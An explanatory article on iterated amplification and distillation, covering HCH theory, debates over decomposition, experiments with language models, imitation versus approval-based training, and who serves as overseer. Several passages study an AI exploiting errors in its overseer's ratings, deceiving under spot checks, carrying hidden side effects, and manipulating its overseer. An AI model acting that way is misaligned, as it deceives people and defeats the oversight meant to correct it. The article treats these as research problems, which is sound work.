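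The proofs have H simulate a computer one step at a time. In Hubinger's first strategy for weak HCH, each copy of H reads the computer's whole memory, carries out one step and passes the updated memory to the next copy. This solves every problem that needs only polynomial memory, since anything larger wouldn't fit in a question that H could read. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) improves on this with a strategy in which no copy sees the whole memory. To find out what the computer does at step i, a copy asks other copies for the computer's state at step i − 1 and the symbols around its current position, and they work those out in the same way. Each question contains little more than a step number and a position. Even a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs step numbers of only 31 digits, so weak HCH can solve problems that take exponential time. In strong HCH, pointers let H treat a memory of any size as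 a linked list and read one item at a time, so strong HCH can solve every problem that some program can solve in finite time.

These results concern the structure of the tree, and they assume that H already knows a program for the problem and follows it without error. They don't address whether people would find a useful way to split a question that nobody knows how to solve. One commenter added that no physical machine could behave like the optimal models in the theorems, so safety arguments based on those models might not apply to anything people could build. Another replied that results about the optimum are still informative, as they are for other learning algorithms, but rejected a literal reading because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, whereas people have fixed limits. For example, a person can solve a tiny instance of a problem in a hard class but can't multiply a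 trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in an easy class.

### What writers mean by "amplification"

In the 2016 definition, amplification is an operation that takes a policy and returns a better one. Writers also use the word for the resulting composite system, or as shorthand for the whole research programme, including distillation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses "imitative amplification" and "approval-based amplification" to name complete training proposals, which differ in how the model learns from the composite system.

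A sentence about amplification can be true in one of these senses and false in another. "Amplification is slow" is true of the composite system, which is slow by design, but it is no objection to the research programme if distillation works. "Amplification preserves alignment" might mean that a team of well-meaning assistants is itself well-meaning, or that the final trained model is well-meaning. The second claim also depends on every round of training.

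Christiano also uses "amplification" for two operations that need not make a policy more capable. One of these, reliability amplification, makes failures rarer, to counter the build-up of errors already seen in the permutation task. Errors build up faster when A⁺ combines more answers. If it combines ten answers, each fails independently 1 per cent of the time, and any one failure can spoil the result, the failure rate rises to about 10 per cent after one round and 63 per cent after two.

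Copies can counteract this by voting. With a 1 per cent failure rate and independent errors, a majority vote of three fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if each copy fails 60 per cent of the time on a question, the vote fails 65 per cent of the time. Christiano's other proposal, security amplification, aims to make it harder to find inputs on which a policy consistently fails.

### Can decomposition reach hard tasks?

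The definitions don't guarantee that A⁺ is better than A on tasks that matter. For that, people must be able to build a solution out of pieces that each copy can handle. Christiano gave an example that he called a hard problem. Suppose H works for one day at a time, has never met calculus, and has to produce a very good textbook on general relativity. Nothing that anyone could show H in a day may be enough to make H understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, none of which has it alone, and they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was the need to work with concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy.

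Christiano was more optimistic when a commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, though he said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or three million person-years. The commenter remained unsure, since one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would be doing.

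Yudkowsky raises a similar challenge in his 2018 critique. He imagines copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic, is clever enough to get as far as algebra in a day, and then stops. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He chooses this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. The agents could do it by mechanically running a computer program that was itself an intelligent AI, but then they wouldn't understand what the program was doing. He also doubts that people of below-average intelligence who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

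Christiano replied that someone should run the experiment. He didn't propose this exact task, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he expected that amplification could do things that looked even harder to him. He thought the dispute was about how far people can decompose thinking, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Both sides rely on intuitions about enormous trees that nobody has run.

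One argument for optimism rests on an estimate of how much extra time makes up for lower ability. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The calculation assumes the point in dispute, which is that the less able thinker would eventually find a proof. It also treats one long life as equivalent to a series of short ones, in which each worker knows only what earlier workers managed to write down.

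Strong HCH may help with the relay, because its notes can grow without limit while each copy reads only a little of them. The copies would then be like ants in a colony, which together accomplish things that no single ant understands. This could resolve the doubt about capability, but it makes it harder to see how each copy's good intentions would control the result.

Another difficulty is that tasks that rely on perception or intuition can be hard to decompose. Go is easy to decompose because each copy can examine one continuation. People can name some of the features they look for in an image, but a translator often knows only that one phrase usually corresponds to another. The decomposition stops there, and the system has to rely on that statistical pattern.

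### Amplifying language models without retraining

Language models have made it easy to test whether many calls to a model can outperform a single call. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed and have it attempt each problem several times, without splitting the problem into parts. The system has to select a good attempt without using the official test results, much as H compared two candidate answers in the 2018 shortest-path task.

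The main experiment uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that require the model to repair or extend real code, with hidden tests to check whether it succeeded. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, makes eight independent attempts at each task. Critics, which are also model calls, first judge each attempt separately. Comparators then judge the remaining attempts in pairs, and the attempt that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer.

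| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, chosen by critics and comparators | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, chosen with perfect hindsight | 79.0% |

Selection therefore gained 9.4 of the 12 points available, or 78 per cent. On hard problems from the MATH collection, it raised accuracy from 48.8 to 71.2 per cent, where the most possible in hindsight was 75.0 per cent. On formal proofs, the gain was smaller, from 19.5 to 25.0 per cent out of a possible 32.3, and could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

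Sunkaraneni and colleagues separate two requirements, coverage and identifiability. Coverage means that at least one proposal is good, and identifiability means that the system can tell it from the others. If a solution takes several steps, they show that the chance of failure at any one step is at most

(1 − α)^k + k²e^(−βm − 2rσ²)

Here k is the number of proposals and α is the chance that a given proposal is good. Each proposal is checked by m critic calls, and each call rejects a bad proposal with probability at least β. Each pair of proposals gets r comparator votes, and each vote picks the better proposal with probability at least ½ + σ. Over L steps, the chance of failure is at most L times the chance for a single step. If one proposal in four is good, a set of eight contains no good proposal about 10 per cent of the time.

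The σ term means that a comparator only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, given enough votes. But with an edge of 0.09, it would take nearly 300 independent votes to guarantee an error below 1 per cent on a single pair. The edge also has to hold for every pair. The experiments measured average edges, and a comparator with a positive average edge can still be consistently wrong on some pairs. More votes would make the result on those pairs worse, as in the reliability example. In practice, extra votes soon stopped helping much. Going from one vote per pair to three raised the share of software tasks solved from 75.5 to 76.2 per cent, and the cost per task from $0.97 to $1.10.

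Giving the comparator access to the code repository improved the results even though the proposals stayed the same. With attempts from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the comparator's edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the success rate from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent. In another setting, a comparator whose preferences didn't match correctness produced worse results than a single attempt. An amplified system can therefore perform worse than the model it is built from, even when the proposals include good answers.

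These results support Christiano and colleagues' modest requirement that a team do somewhat better than a single copy. They cover one round of amplification, with no distillation and no human. The tests mostly involve choosing between finished answers, although the theory also applies to intermediate steps.

Selection is also limited by the attempts it has to choose from. Of the 118 software tasks that the main system failed, 105 had no correct solution among the eight attempts, and doubling the attempts to 16 raised the hindsight figure only from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent. If a model has no chance of answering a question correctly, choosing among its attempts won't help, and a perfect copy of the amplified system would fail on that question too. This is an obstruction, in Christiano's sense, for amplification by selection alone.

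Decomposition can overcome such a blind spot because it can assemble an answer that no copy proposed. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) covers decomposed prompting, in which one language model writes a short program of sub-queries. A controller sends each sub-query to a component that handles that kind of query and passes the results along. The model that writes the program fills the role of H, and the components fill the role of A.

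*Cog-Rethinker* (2025) tests decomposition on problems where all of a model's direct attempts fail, leaving no correct attempt to select. The system retrieves a worked decomposition of a similar problem and has the model try again by splitting its own problem in the same way. The model then solves some of these problems, and the system adds their decompositions to its stock of examples, so people don't have to write them all. Some successes may come from the extra attempts rather than the decomposition, since the model might have succeeded directly with more tries. The method also relies on known correct answers to tell which decompositions worked, and nobody has such answers for the tasks that motivated iterated amplification.

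## Distillation: copying answers or earning approval

An amplified system is slow and takes a lot of resources to run, so each round ends by training a single model to do its work quickly. The new model can learn to copy the amplified system's answers, as in the 2018 experiments, or to give answers that the amplified system rates highly. Writers call both methods distillation, although the two can produce models that behave very differently.

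### The ordinary meaning and this one

In most machine-learning work, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is a small model that takes less computing power to run and performs nearly as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant, on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every point in that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student may learn the teacher's errors, but its training does not change the teacher.

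In iterated amplification, A[n+1] need not be smaller than A[n]. Distillation saves computation by replacing many calls to A[n] with one call to A[n+1]. The teacher, Amplify(H, A[n]), contains the student's predecessor, and the student will be part of the next teacher, so a mistake in copying also affects what later models learn. The AI company Deep Cogito uses "distillation" similarly. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* presents the company's language models as products of IDA, in which distillation writes the results of a compute-intensive thinking process back into the model's parameters.

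Training on ratings departs further from the ordinary meaning of "distillation", because the amplified system may never produce its own answer for the new model to copy.

### The two objectives

Let π(a | q) be the probability that the new model gives answer a to question q. In imitation-based distillation, the amplified system answers each training question, and training maximises

J_imitation = E[log π(a | q)], with a drawn from Amplify(H, A[n]).

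E stands for the average over training questions and answers. This average is highest when the model's probabilities match those of the amplified system. If the amplified system answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, a perfect copy does the same.

In approval-based distillation, the new model proposes an answer and the amplified system rates it. Let R(q, a) be the amplified system's reply when someone asks how good answer a is to question q. Training maximises

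J_approval = E[R(q, a)], with a drawn from the new model.

A model that does this perfectly gives the top-rated answer every time, even if the amplified system would never have thought of it.

To improve the model, training needs the gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters. It can't calculate how a small change in the parameters would affect a rating, because the rating comes from a process that it can't differentiate. A standard method called REINFORCE estimates the gradient from sampled answers instead:

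∇J_approval = E[R(q, a) ∇log π(a | q)], with a drawn from the new model.

For imitation, the gradient is

∇J_imitation = E[∇log π(a | q)], with a drawn from Amplify(H, A[n]).

Both formulas contain ∇log π(a | q), the change that makes answer a more likely. Under imitation, the amplified system chooses the answers, and training reinforces them all equally. Under approval, the model chooses the answers, and the rating determines how strongly training reinforces each one. Approval can therefore reinforce only answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas imitation can train it on an answer it would never have tried.

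Rohin Shah asked why this needed reinforcement learning. The usual difficulty in reinforcement learning is working out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward, but here one answer gets one rating. Christiano replied that a language model writes its answer one word at a time, so training still needs REINFORCE, along with a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected rating. Subtracting the baseline from the rating R makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Shah then restated the problem in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the answer so far, each action adds a word, and only the action that ends the answer earns a reward.

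R can be a comparison instead of a score. In the setup Christiano called the default, the model samples two answers and a human, who can ask the AI subquestions, decides which is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that win such comparisons.

### Whether the two converge

William Saunders, one of Evans's co-authors, was puzzled about what approval could add over several rounds. Suppose imitation has produced a system that judges how good each action is in an Atari game, and reinforcement learning trains a player to choose the actions this system rates highest. Improving the player doesn't obviously improve the system's judgments, so progress seems to stop there. He argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (posted as William_S, 2019) that imitation and approval can perform the same tasks in much the same way if computation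 is unlimited.

His imitation update starts with the model's current answer, samples other possible answers, has the amplified system rate each one, and keeps the highest-rated one. Training then makes that answer more likely. His reinforcement-learning update is REINFORCE. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates lead to the answer a that maximises R(q, a).

Wei Dai didn't see why imitation would involve looking for this answer. A copy should answer as the amplified system would, so if that system searches only a few possibilities, perhaps for safety, the copy should reproduce the result of that limited search. Shah agreed that neither update sounded like imitation. If you replace the amplified system's rating in Saunders's "imitation" update with any other reward, you get an ordinary reinforcement-learning method that combines random search with gradient steps.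 To imitate the amplified system, Shah said, you would ask it many questions, record its answers and train the model on those pairs. The 2018 experiments did this.

Dai and Shah were right about the algorithm. The two updates converge because Saunders built a search for the highest rating into both. However, his reply describes a case in which true imitation has the same result. The person the model imitates may use any procedure, including searching every possible output for the one with the highest rating. A faithful copy of that person's system would then return the top-rated answer too. Instructions could forbid such searches, but someone would have to work out which limited searches are safe and whether the system could still do difficult tasks using only those.

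Saunders also resolved his Atari puzzle. To judge an action, the amplified system may have to ask what information about the action's consequences would be most useful. That question has many possible answers, and reinforcement learning can find better ones. With better information, the system judges actions better and can train a better player. Saunders was most optimistic about systems that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, although he thought pure imitation was still useful for reasoning about alignment.

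### What one error in the ratings can do

An invented example shows how much the two objectives can differ. A question has three possible answers: a good one with a true quality of 0.9, a passable one with 0.6 and a worthless one with 0. The amplified system rates the first two correctly, but it rates the worthless answer 1.0 because that answer contains a misleading argument. When the amplified system answers the question itself, it gives the good answer 70 per cent of the time, the passable one 30 per cent of the time and the worthless one once in a million times.

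A perfect imitator keeps these proportions, and its answers have an average quality of 0.81. A perfect approval-maximiser always gives the worthless answer.

A real training run might take a long time to find the error. If the model starts as a perfect imitator and its probabilities stay fixed, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the worthless answer at least once in 1,000 attempts, but a 63 per cent chance in a million attempts. Once the model produces that answer, REINFORCE makes it more likely. Dai raised this concern about both Saunders's update and Christiano's plans. Researchers had trained models on learned rewards without this kind of failure, but Dai suspected they had not used enough computation to find the exploits.

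One safeguard that Christiano suggested is to stop the model from moving too far from an attempted imitation. A common way to do this is to maximise

E[R(q, a)] − β × KL(π, π_imitation),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the imitator's, and β sets the cost of moving. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π_imitation(a | q) × e^(R(q, a)/β). In the example, this has the following effects:

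| Training objective | Good answer | Passable answer | Worthless answer | Average rating | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70% | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Approval, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.0004% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Approval, β = 0.01 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Approval, β = 0.005 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Approval only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

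A little optimisation is better than imitation here, because it removes most of the passable answers and still almost never finds the error. With a penalty 20 times weaker, the model gives the worthless answer almost every time. The average rating keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so a developer who sees only the ratings can't tell when to stop.

Dai and Christiano also mentioned quantilisation, which picks at random from the top-rated fraction of a trusted policy's answers. If the model picks from the top-rated tenth of the imitator's answers, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, so the worthless answer appears at most once in 100,000 answers. The same limit applies to a brilliant answer that the imitator almost never gives.

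Christiano thought these constraints might help, but that developers would have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway. A competitive AI needs to search for highly rated actions when people use it, and the people inside an amplified system also optimise. Dai answered that a search by the overseer is probably safer than one by the training process. The overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to consider and which kinds to avoid, whereas the designer of a training process has to set limits in advance for every situation. This is a reason to prefer imitation even if the amplified system does some searching.

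Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification, which would make harmful inputs harder to find. He acknowledged that it removes only the vulnerabilities that come from the human, not those that the learning process introduces. Saunders suggested that the overseer could use more computation on each rating as training tries more answers, or reject anything doubtful and lose some good answers as a result. He described both as hopes that still needed working out. More computation helps only if every misleading answer can be caught with some finite amount of scrutiny.

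### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

In the comments on Saunders's post, Christiano said he usually describes reinforcement learning as the intended distillation step, except perhaps when he compares the method to AlphaGo Zero. The shorthand "train A to imitate the amplified system" therefore describes the 2018 experiments better than it describes his plan. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says it is a common misconception that the plan is only repeated imitation. The distillation it describes combines imitation, reinforcement learning with rewards that the amplified system helps to specify, and training against rare but serious failures. Imitation mainly gets the new model started, and most of the assurance that the model is aligned comes from the amplified system's judgements of the model's answers and reasoning.

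Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can divide up difficult thinking, also moved from imitation towards approval. Dai later summarised the reasons as he understood them from an email conversation with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger. Christiano's main concern was that amplification would eventually produce a system too capable for the new model to copy. Training would then produce the closest available approximation, which might not keep the properties that made the original good.

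Christiano illustrated this with a robot that learns to pick up a glass by imitating a successful movement. The robot may follow nearly the same path and still miss the glass. Similarly, a 300-word answer may depend on one figure, but imitation scores the model on every word, so a model of limited ability may gain more by matching the style than by getting the figure right. A rating can depend mainly on the figure. Training on ratings also lets the model use a simpler method that it can carry out, even if the amplified system would have used a more sophisticated one.

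A model that copies word by word also has to predict how the amplified system would continue a half-finished answer, which may be harder than writing a satisfactory answer of its own. More generally, Christiano thinks that exactly imitating an expert is usually much harder than doing the expert's task.

Saunders also expected approval to be easier to test with people, partly because of the size of the question trees that tasks require. He still leaned towards imitation wherever it was feasible.

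Dai suggested a way to keep using imitation when the amplified system becomes too capable to copy. The overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder until the model stops learning. It would then step back and try another kind of improvement. Dai received no reply. The simplified answers would still have to be better than A[n]'s, or the round would gain nothing.

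Approval, for its part, requires an overseer that can judge answers it didn't write. According to the FAQ, this is feasible because the new model should be stronger than A[n] but much weaker than Amplify(H, A[n]). The amplified system would occasionally examine the model's reasoning thoroughly and impose a severe penalty if it found deception. Suppose a deceptive answer gains G if nobody examines it and costs L if someone does, and the amplified system examines a share p of answers. Deception doesn't pay if

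pL > (1 − p)G.

If 1 per cent of answers are examined, L must be more than 99 times G. This assumes that an examination always detects deception, and achieving that is the unsolved problem of informed oversight. Christiano accepted that this problem might make it too hard to construct an adequate reward. He still saw no advantage in avoiding approval, because he thought all of these approaches to preventing malign failures would also need informed oversight.

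### Separate names

One reader of Cotra's post considered the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names. The reader also wondered whether Christiano had abandoned the reward version, but he usually intended that version. Saunders called the two versions "Imitation-IA" and "RL-IA". Hubinger uses "imitative amplification" for training to approximate HCH as closely as possible, and "approval-based amplification" for training on an approval signal from an amplified overseer.

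Hubinger's labels are useful because they name the objective, not the algorithm. Christiano often uses "imitation learning" to mean a method that itself uses reinforcement learning or something like it. For example, a second model can try to distinguish the copy's answers from the original's, while the copy learns to make them indistinguishable. So a scheme that uses reinforcement learning may reward the copy either for resembling the original or for earning approval.

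Hubinger prefers imitative amplification because its perfect result would be HCH, a tree of people whose behaviour we can at least reason about. In approval-based amplification, the human in each round consults a model that maximises approval, so the tree contains approval-maximising models between the people. Each model gives the answer that its descendants in the tree would approve of most, which can mean exploiting errors in their judgement. Hubinger argues that the perfect result is therefore different from a model whose answers HCH would rate most highly. He considered having people write their own answers first and then rate how closely the model's answer matches, but doubted that this would help, since they would still see the model's answer and it could influence the rating.

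Saunders replied that the two classes are distinct only if the people in HCH don't search for whatever earns the most approval. He agreed that imitation is more likely to be safe for problems they can solve without such a search. But he worried that many problems require one, including finding better ways to break up questions than people already know.

### How exact a copy has to be

Imitation appeals to people who distrust rewards, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky called this the most interesting idea in capability amplification. Perfect imitation would avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can test whether the program solves the cube, but you can't easily test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone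 signals. Training the AI to pass the test rewards X, solving the cube, but doesn't rule out a hidden Y. A perfect imitation of a human programmer would include a hidden Y only if the programmer would have.

This protection depends on the kind of errors the imitation makes. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less able. He would expect the protection to fail quickly if the copy's outputs were only numerically close to the original's, because small, deliberately chosen changes can have large effects. A copy that only had to pass as human in conversation could have any dangerous property that people can't detect.

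He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from that of the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku than to build one that beats him. People are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that imitated people exactly would therefore probably be more intelligent than they are, and developers would need to make this very powerful system safe before they could use it for amplification. A weaker AI would avoid that danger, but it would imitate people inexactly, so the original guarantee would no longer apply.

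Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he thought it implausible and didn't rely on it. He had two other ways to deal with hidden side effects. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer with access to the model's reasoning would recognise when an action served a harmful purpose. The second was to use techniques to look for situations where the model was likely to behave badly, or to provide evidence that there were none. An imperfect copy could then make many mistakes without pursuing harmful ends, and amplification would have to make up for its incompetence.

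Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone showed that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that imitation is safe because the copy resembles a person, but Christiano's case depends on whether overseers can detect the dangerous differences between the copy and the person. Yudkowsky's argument also limits what follows from Hubinger's preference for imitation, because a perfect imitator would reproduce HCH, but an actual model would fall short in ways nobody has specified.

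### How strong the first model is

Yudkowsky's argument would be especially damaging if the method had to start with a nearly perfect copy of a person. Cotra's account gives that impression, since it assumes A[0] comes close to human ability. In 2018, Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. Vladimir Slepnev replied that alignment depends heavily on how an AI behaves in extreme situations, which is hard to test. Even the first model might match H in ordinary situations and diverge in extreme ones.

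Christiano expected a model in an unusual situation to fall back on habits that had been useful in training. The important thing to him was that it would remain corrigible. This required that corrigibility be easy enough to learn and that other techniques prevent catastrophic failures outside the training range. He was not certain of either. His answer doesn't depend on A[0] being as capable as H. In this discussion, he reportedly said he would probably correct Cotra's assumption.

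Other descriptions start from a much weaker system. Christiano has said the idea is to begin with a weak AI, which a human can train because the human is smarter. The FAQ gives the hypothetical example of a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia, with limits on how long it can reflect, so that it can't do anything dangerous that the overseer would fail to recognise. Christiano also expects AI to become capable of causing a catastrophe before it can imitate a person exactly, which would make a near-perfect copy a poor place to start.

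The notation adds to the confusion. A[0] differs between Cotra's pseudocode and her story, and in an explanation by Shah that leaves out distillation, the starting agent A₀ is a person who answers questions after a day's thought. That person is at human level by definition, but the first trained model need not be. Shah also pointed out that "human-level" depends on the human and the task. He would do better than his correspondent on questions about the culture of Berkeley, California, and worse on questions about Wikipedia's.

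Starting with a weak model avoids the need for near-perfect imitation. But the weaker each copy is, the more the team has to accomplish by dividing up the task, and the more Yudkowsky's doubts about teams of limited agents matter.

### What a copy keeps

Even a successful copy may not retain knowledge in a form that the next round can use. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, Dai described a search for a string of zeros and ones that satisfies some condition. Testing every string of length d takes about 2^d steps. Suppose a model learns to do this faster by picking up a rule that usually predicts the first digit from the question. The next amplified system has to search strings one digit longer. It splits them into those that start with 0 and those that start with 1, and gives each half to a copy. The rule about the first digit doesn't help with either half, and the copy at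 the top can't use the rule because it can't access what it has learned.

Saunders suggested that the amplified system also train the model to estimate how likely a partial string is to lead to a solution. The top copy could then ask about both halves and search the more promising one first. This speeds up the average search but not the worst case. Dai pointed out that the method works only for knowledge that can take the form of such an estimate. Saunders replied that the model doesn't have to pass on every rule it learns, only enough to keep extending the search.

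Yin and colleagues tested whether learned improvements carry over from one round to the next in language models. They used self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The student sees only a mathematics problem and writes a response. The teacher also sees a correct solution, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. An earlier method kept the teacher frozen at its starting state. Yin and colleagues instead replaced the teacher with the latest version of the model after every update, which makes the procedure recursive like IDA. But the teacher's advantage comes from a known solution, not from delegating or thinking longer, so the method applies only to problems that someone has already solved.

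They trained four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. The table gives results for three of them on 120 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| System | Accuracy, 1.7B | Accuracy, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Tokens per response, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.2% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 3,922 |
| Earlier method, frozen teacher | 10.4% | 22.9% | 30.4% | 6,009 |
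| Updated teacher | 23.3% | 60.0% | 65.8% | 19,046 |
| Updated teacher plus training on shorter answers | 26.9% | 61.9% | 66.0% | 17,561 |
| Original model in "thinking" mode | 36.9% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 18,120 |

The two methods also differ in how they show the teacher the solution. Freezing the teacher instead of updating it, with everything else unchanged, reduced accuracy from 65.8 to 48.0 per cent for the 8B model and from 60.0 to 25.3 per cent for the 4B model.

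The teacher's behaviour on wrong answers helps to explain the difference. At the end of an incorrect response, a frozen teacher gave stopping an average probability of 94.5 per cent, even though it had seen the correct solution. Where the student had begun to correct itself with a word such as "Wait", the teacher gave that word a probability of only 22 per cent. In a run with an updated teacher, the probability of stopping fell from 90.4 to 41.3 per cent over 200 training steps, while the probability of the correcting word rose from 32.8 to 77.4 per cent. The student had learned to revise its work, and the next teacher's guidance then favoured revision.

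An unwanted habit spread in the same way. The 8B model's responses became nearly five times as long. Amplification is supposed to do the slow thinking so that the distilled model can answer quickly, but this model learned to do more slow thinking itself. Its accuracy is also close to what the original model achieved in thinking mode, so much of the gain may come from bringing out an existing ability. But length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the model from the earlier method reached only 30.8 per cent when the researchers made it continue to 16,384 tokens.

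To shorten the responses, Yin and colleagues had the model rewrite its own work without seeing the solution, then trained it on the rewrites that were both shorter and correct. Combined with the updated teacher, this cut response length by about 8 per cent for the 8B model and 11 per cent for the 4B model without reducing accuracy, but it made the 1.7B model's responses longer. When they trained the 8B model on the short rewrites alone, its accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent. Short, correct answers were not enough to teach the reasoning that had produced them, so a distillation step that copies only an amplified system's final answers could fail in the same way.

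The results also depended on how the training measured the difference between teacher and student. Forward KL weights each difference by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 50 per cent while the student gives it 1 per cent. Forward KL is then 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64, so forward KL puts more pressure on the student to learn the missing correction. With the 8B model, forward KL led to 66.0 per cent accuracy and reverse KL to 60.4 per cent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, led to 18.0 per cent, which is below the original model's accuracy.

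## The overseer: who or what holds the role

Both kinds of distillation need an overseer, either to write answers for the new model to copy or to rate the model's own answers. Christiano first gave this role to one imagined person. Later writers have given it to a person with assistants, a whole amplified system, a model that predicts a person, and a short program. People often defend iterated amplification on the grounds that the overseer is smarter than the model it trains. This is plausible if the overseer is an amplified system, but it eventually stops being true if the overseer is a person.

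### Hugh and Arthur

In Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a person called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their consequences, whether or not anyone would approve of the actions themselves.

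Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. This lets Hugh oversee many agents at once and still have time for other things. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would say if he had hours to think about each decision, powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight. In a version that learns from examples, the real Hugh sometimes enters a rating, and Arthur uses it to improve later predictions.

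An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer along with the agent. Arthur could advise Hugh while Hugh rates actions, as A does for H in Amplify(H, A). Arthur could also oversee its own, more powerful successor, in which case an AI would replace Hugh as overseer.

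Arthur may change its own overseer if Hugh approves. One reader objected that a manipulator could persuade Hugh to hand over the role, which would be easier than influencing every later decision. The reader suggested requiring an outside observer to approve the change as well, but a manipulator might deceive the observer too.

Hugh's ratings have to allow for what Arthur doesn't know. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh could instead give 1 for the right choice, 0.995 for an unnecessary detour and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing would still have an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour would have about 0.995, so Arthur would take it. Hugh can set such ratings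 more easily if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

Another reader imagined showing a perfect simulation of Hugh a description of every action Arthur could take. Hugh would give the top rating to an action whose description brainwashed him. Christiano replied that the harm would come from describing the action to Hugh, not from carrying it out, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes actions, which iterated amplification is meant to ensure. He acknowledged that even a stupid process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough.

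### What writers call the overseer

| Overseer | Where the word has this meaning | What limits this overseer |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | Hugh in the first round, before he has useful assistants | What one person can understand |
| H with assistants | Hugh, after asking copies of A[n] for help with a rating | Whether H can tell good help from bad |
| Amplify(H, A[n]) as a whole | Cotra's account of the rounds after the first | How well H and the copies divide up the work |
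| A learned predictor of H, with copies of A | Amplify(H′, A) in the 2018 experiments | How accurately H′ predicts H |
| A program | The hand-written H in the same experiments | The rules its author wrote |
| Engineers who write a reward function | Christiano's discussions of reinforcement learning | Whether the function expresses what the user wants |

"H with assistants" and "Amplify(H, A[n])" can refer to the same person and models at work, but with the first, "the overseer" means H, and with the second it means the whole system. Suppose H asks whether a large program is secure, copies of A examine all of it, and H reads ten summaries. If one copy found a harmless-looking flaw and left it out of its summary, the system contains that information but H has never heard of it. Whether "the overseer" knows about the flaw depends on which meaning the writer intends.

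A learned predictor can also be part of either the overseer or the agent. In the 2018 experiments, H′ is part of the overseer. Arthur's prediction of Hugh is part of the agent, and Hugh remains the overseer even if he says nothing. A new rating from Hugh can correct Arthur directly, whereas a new transcript from H corrects H′, which then has to generate better answers for A.

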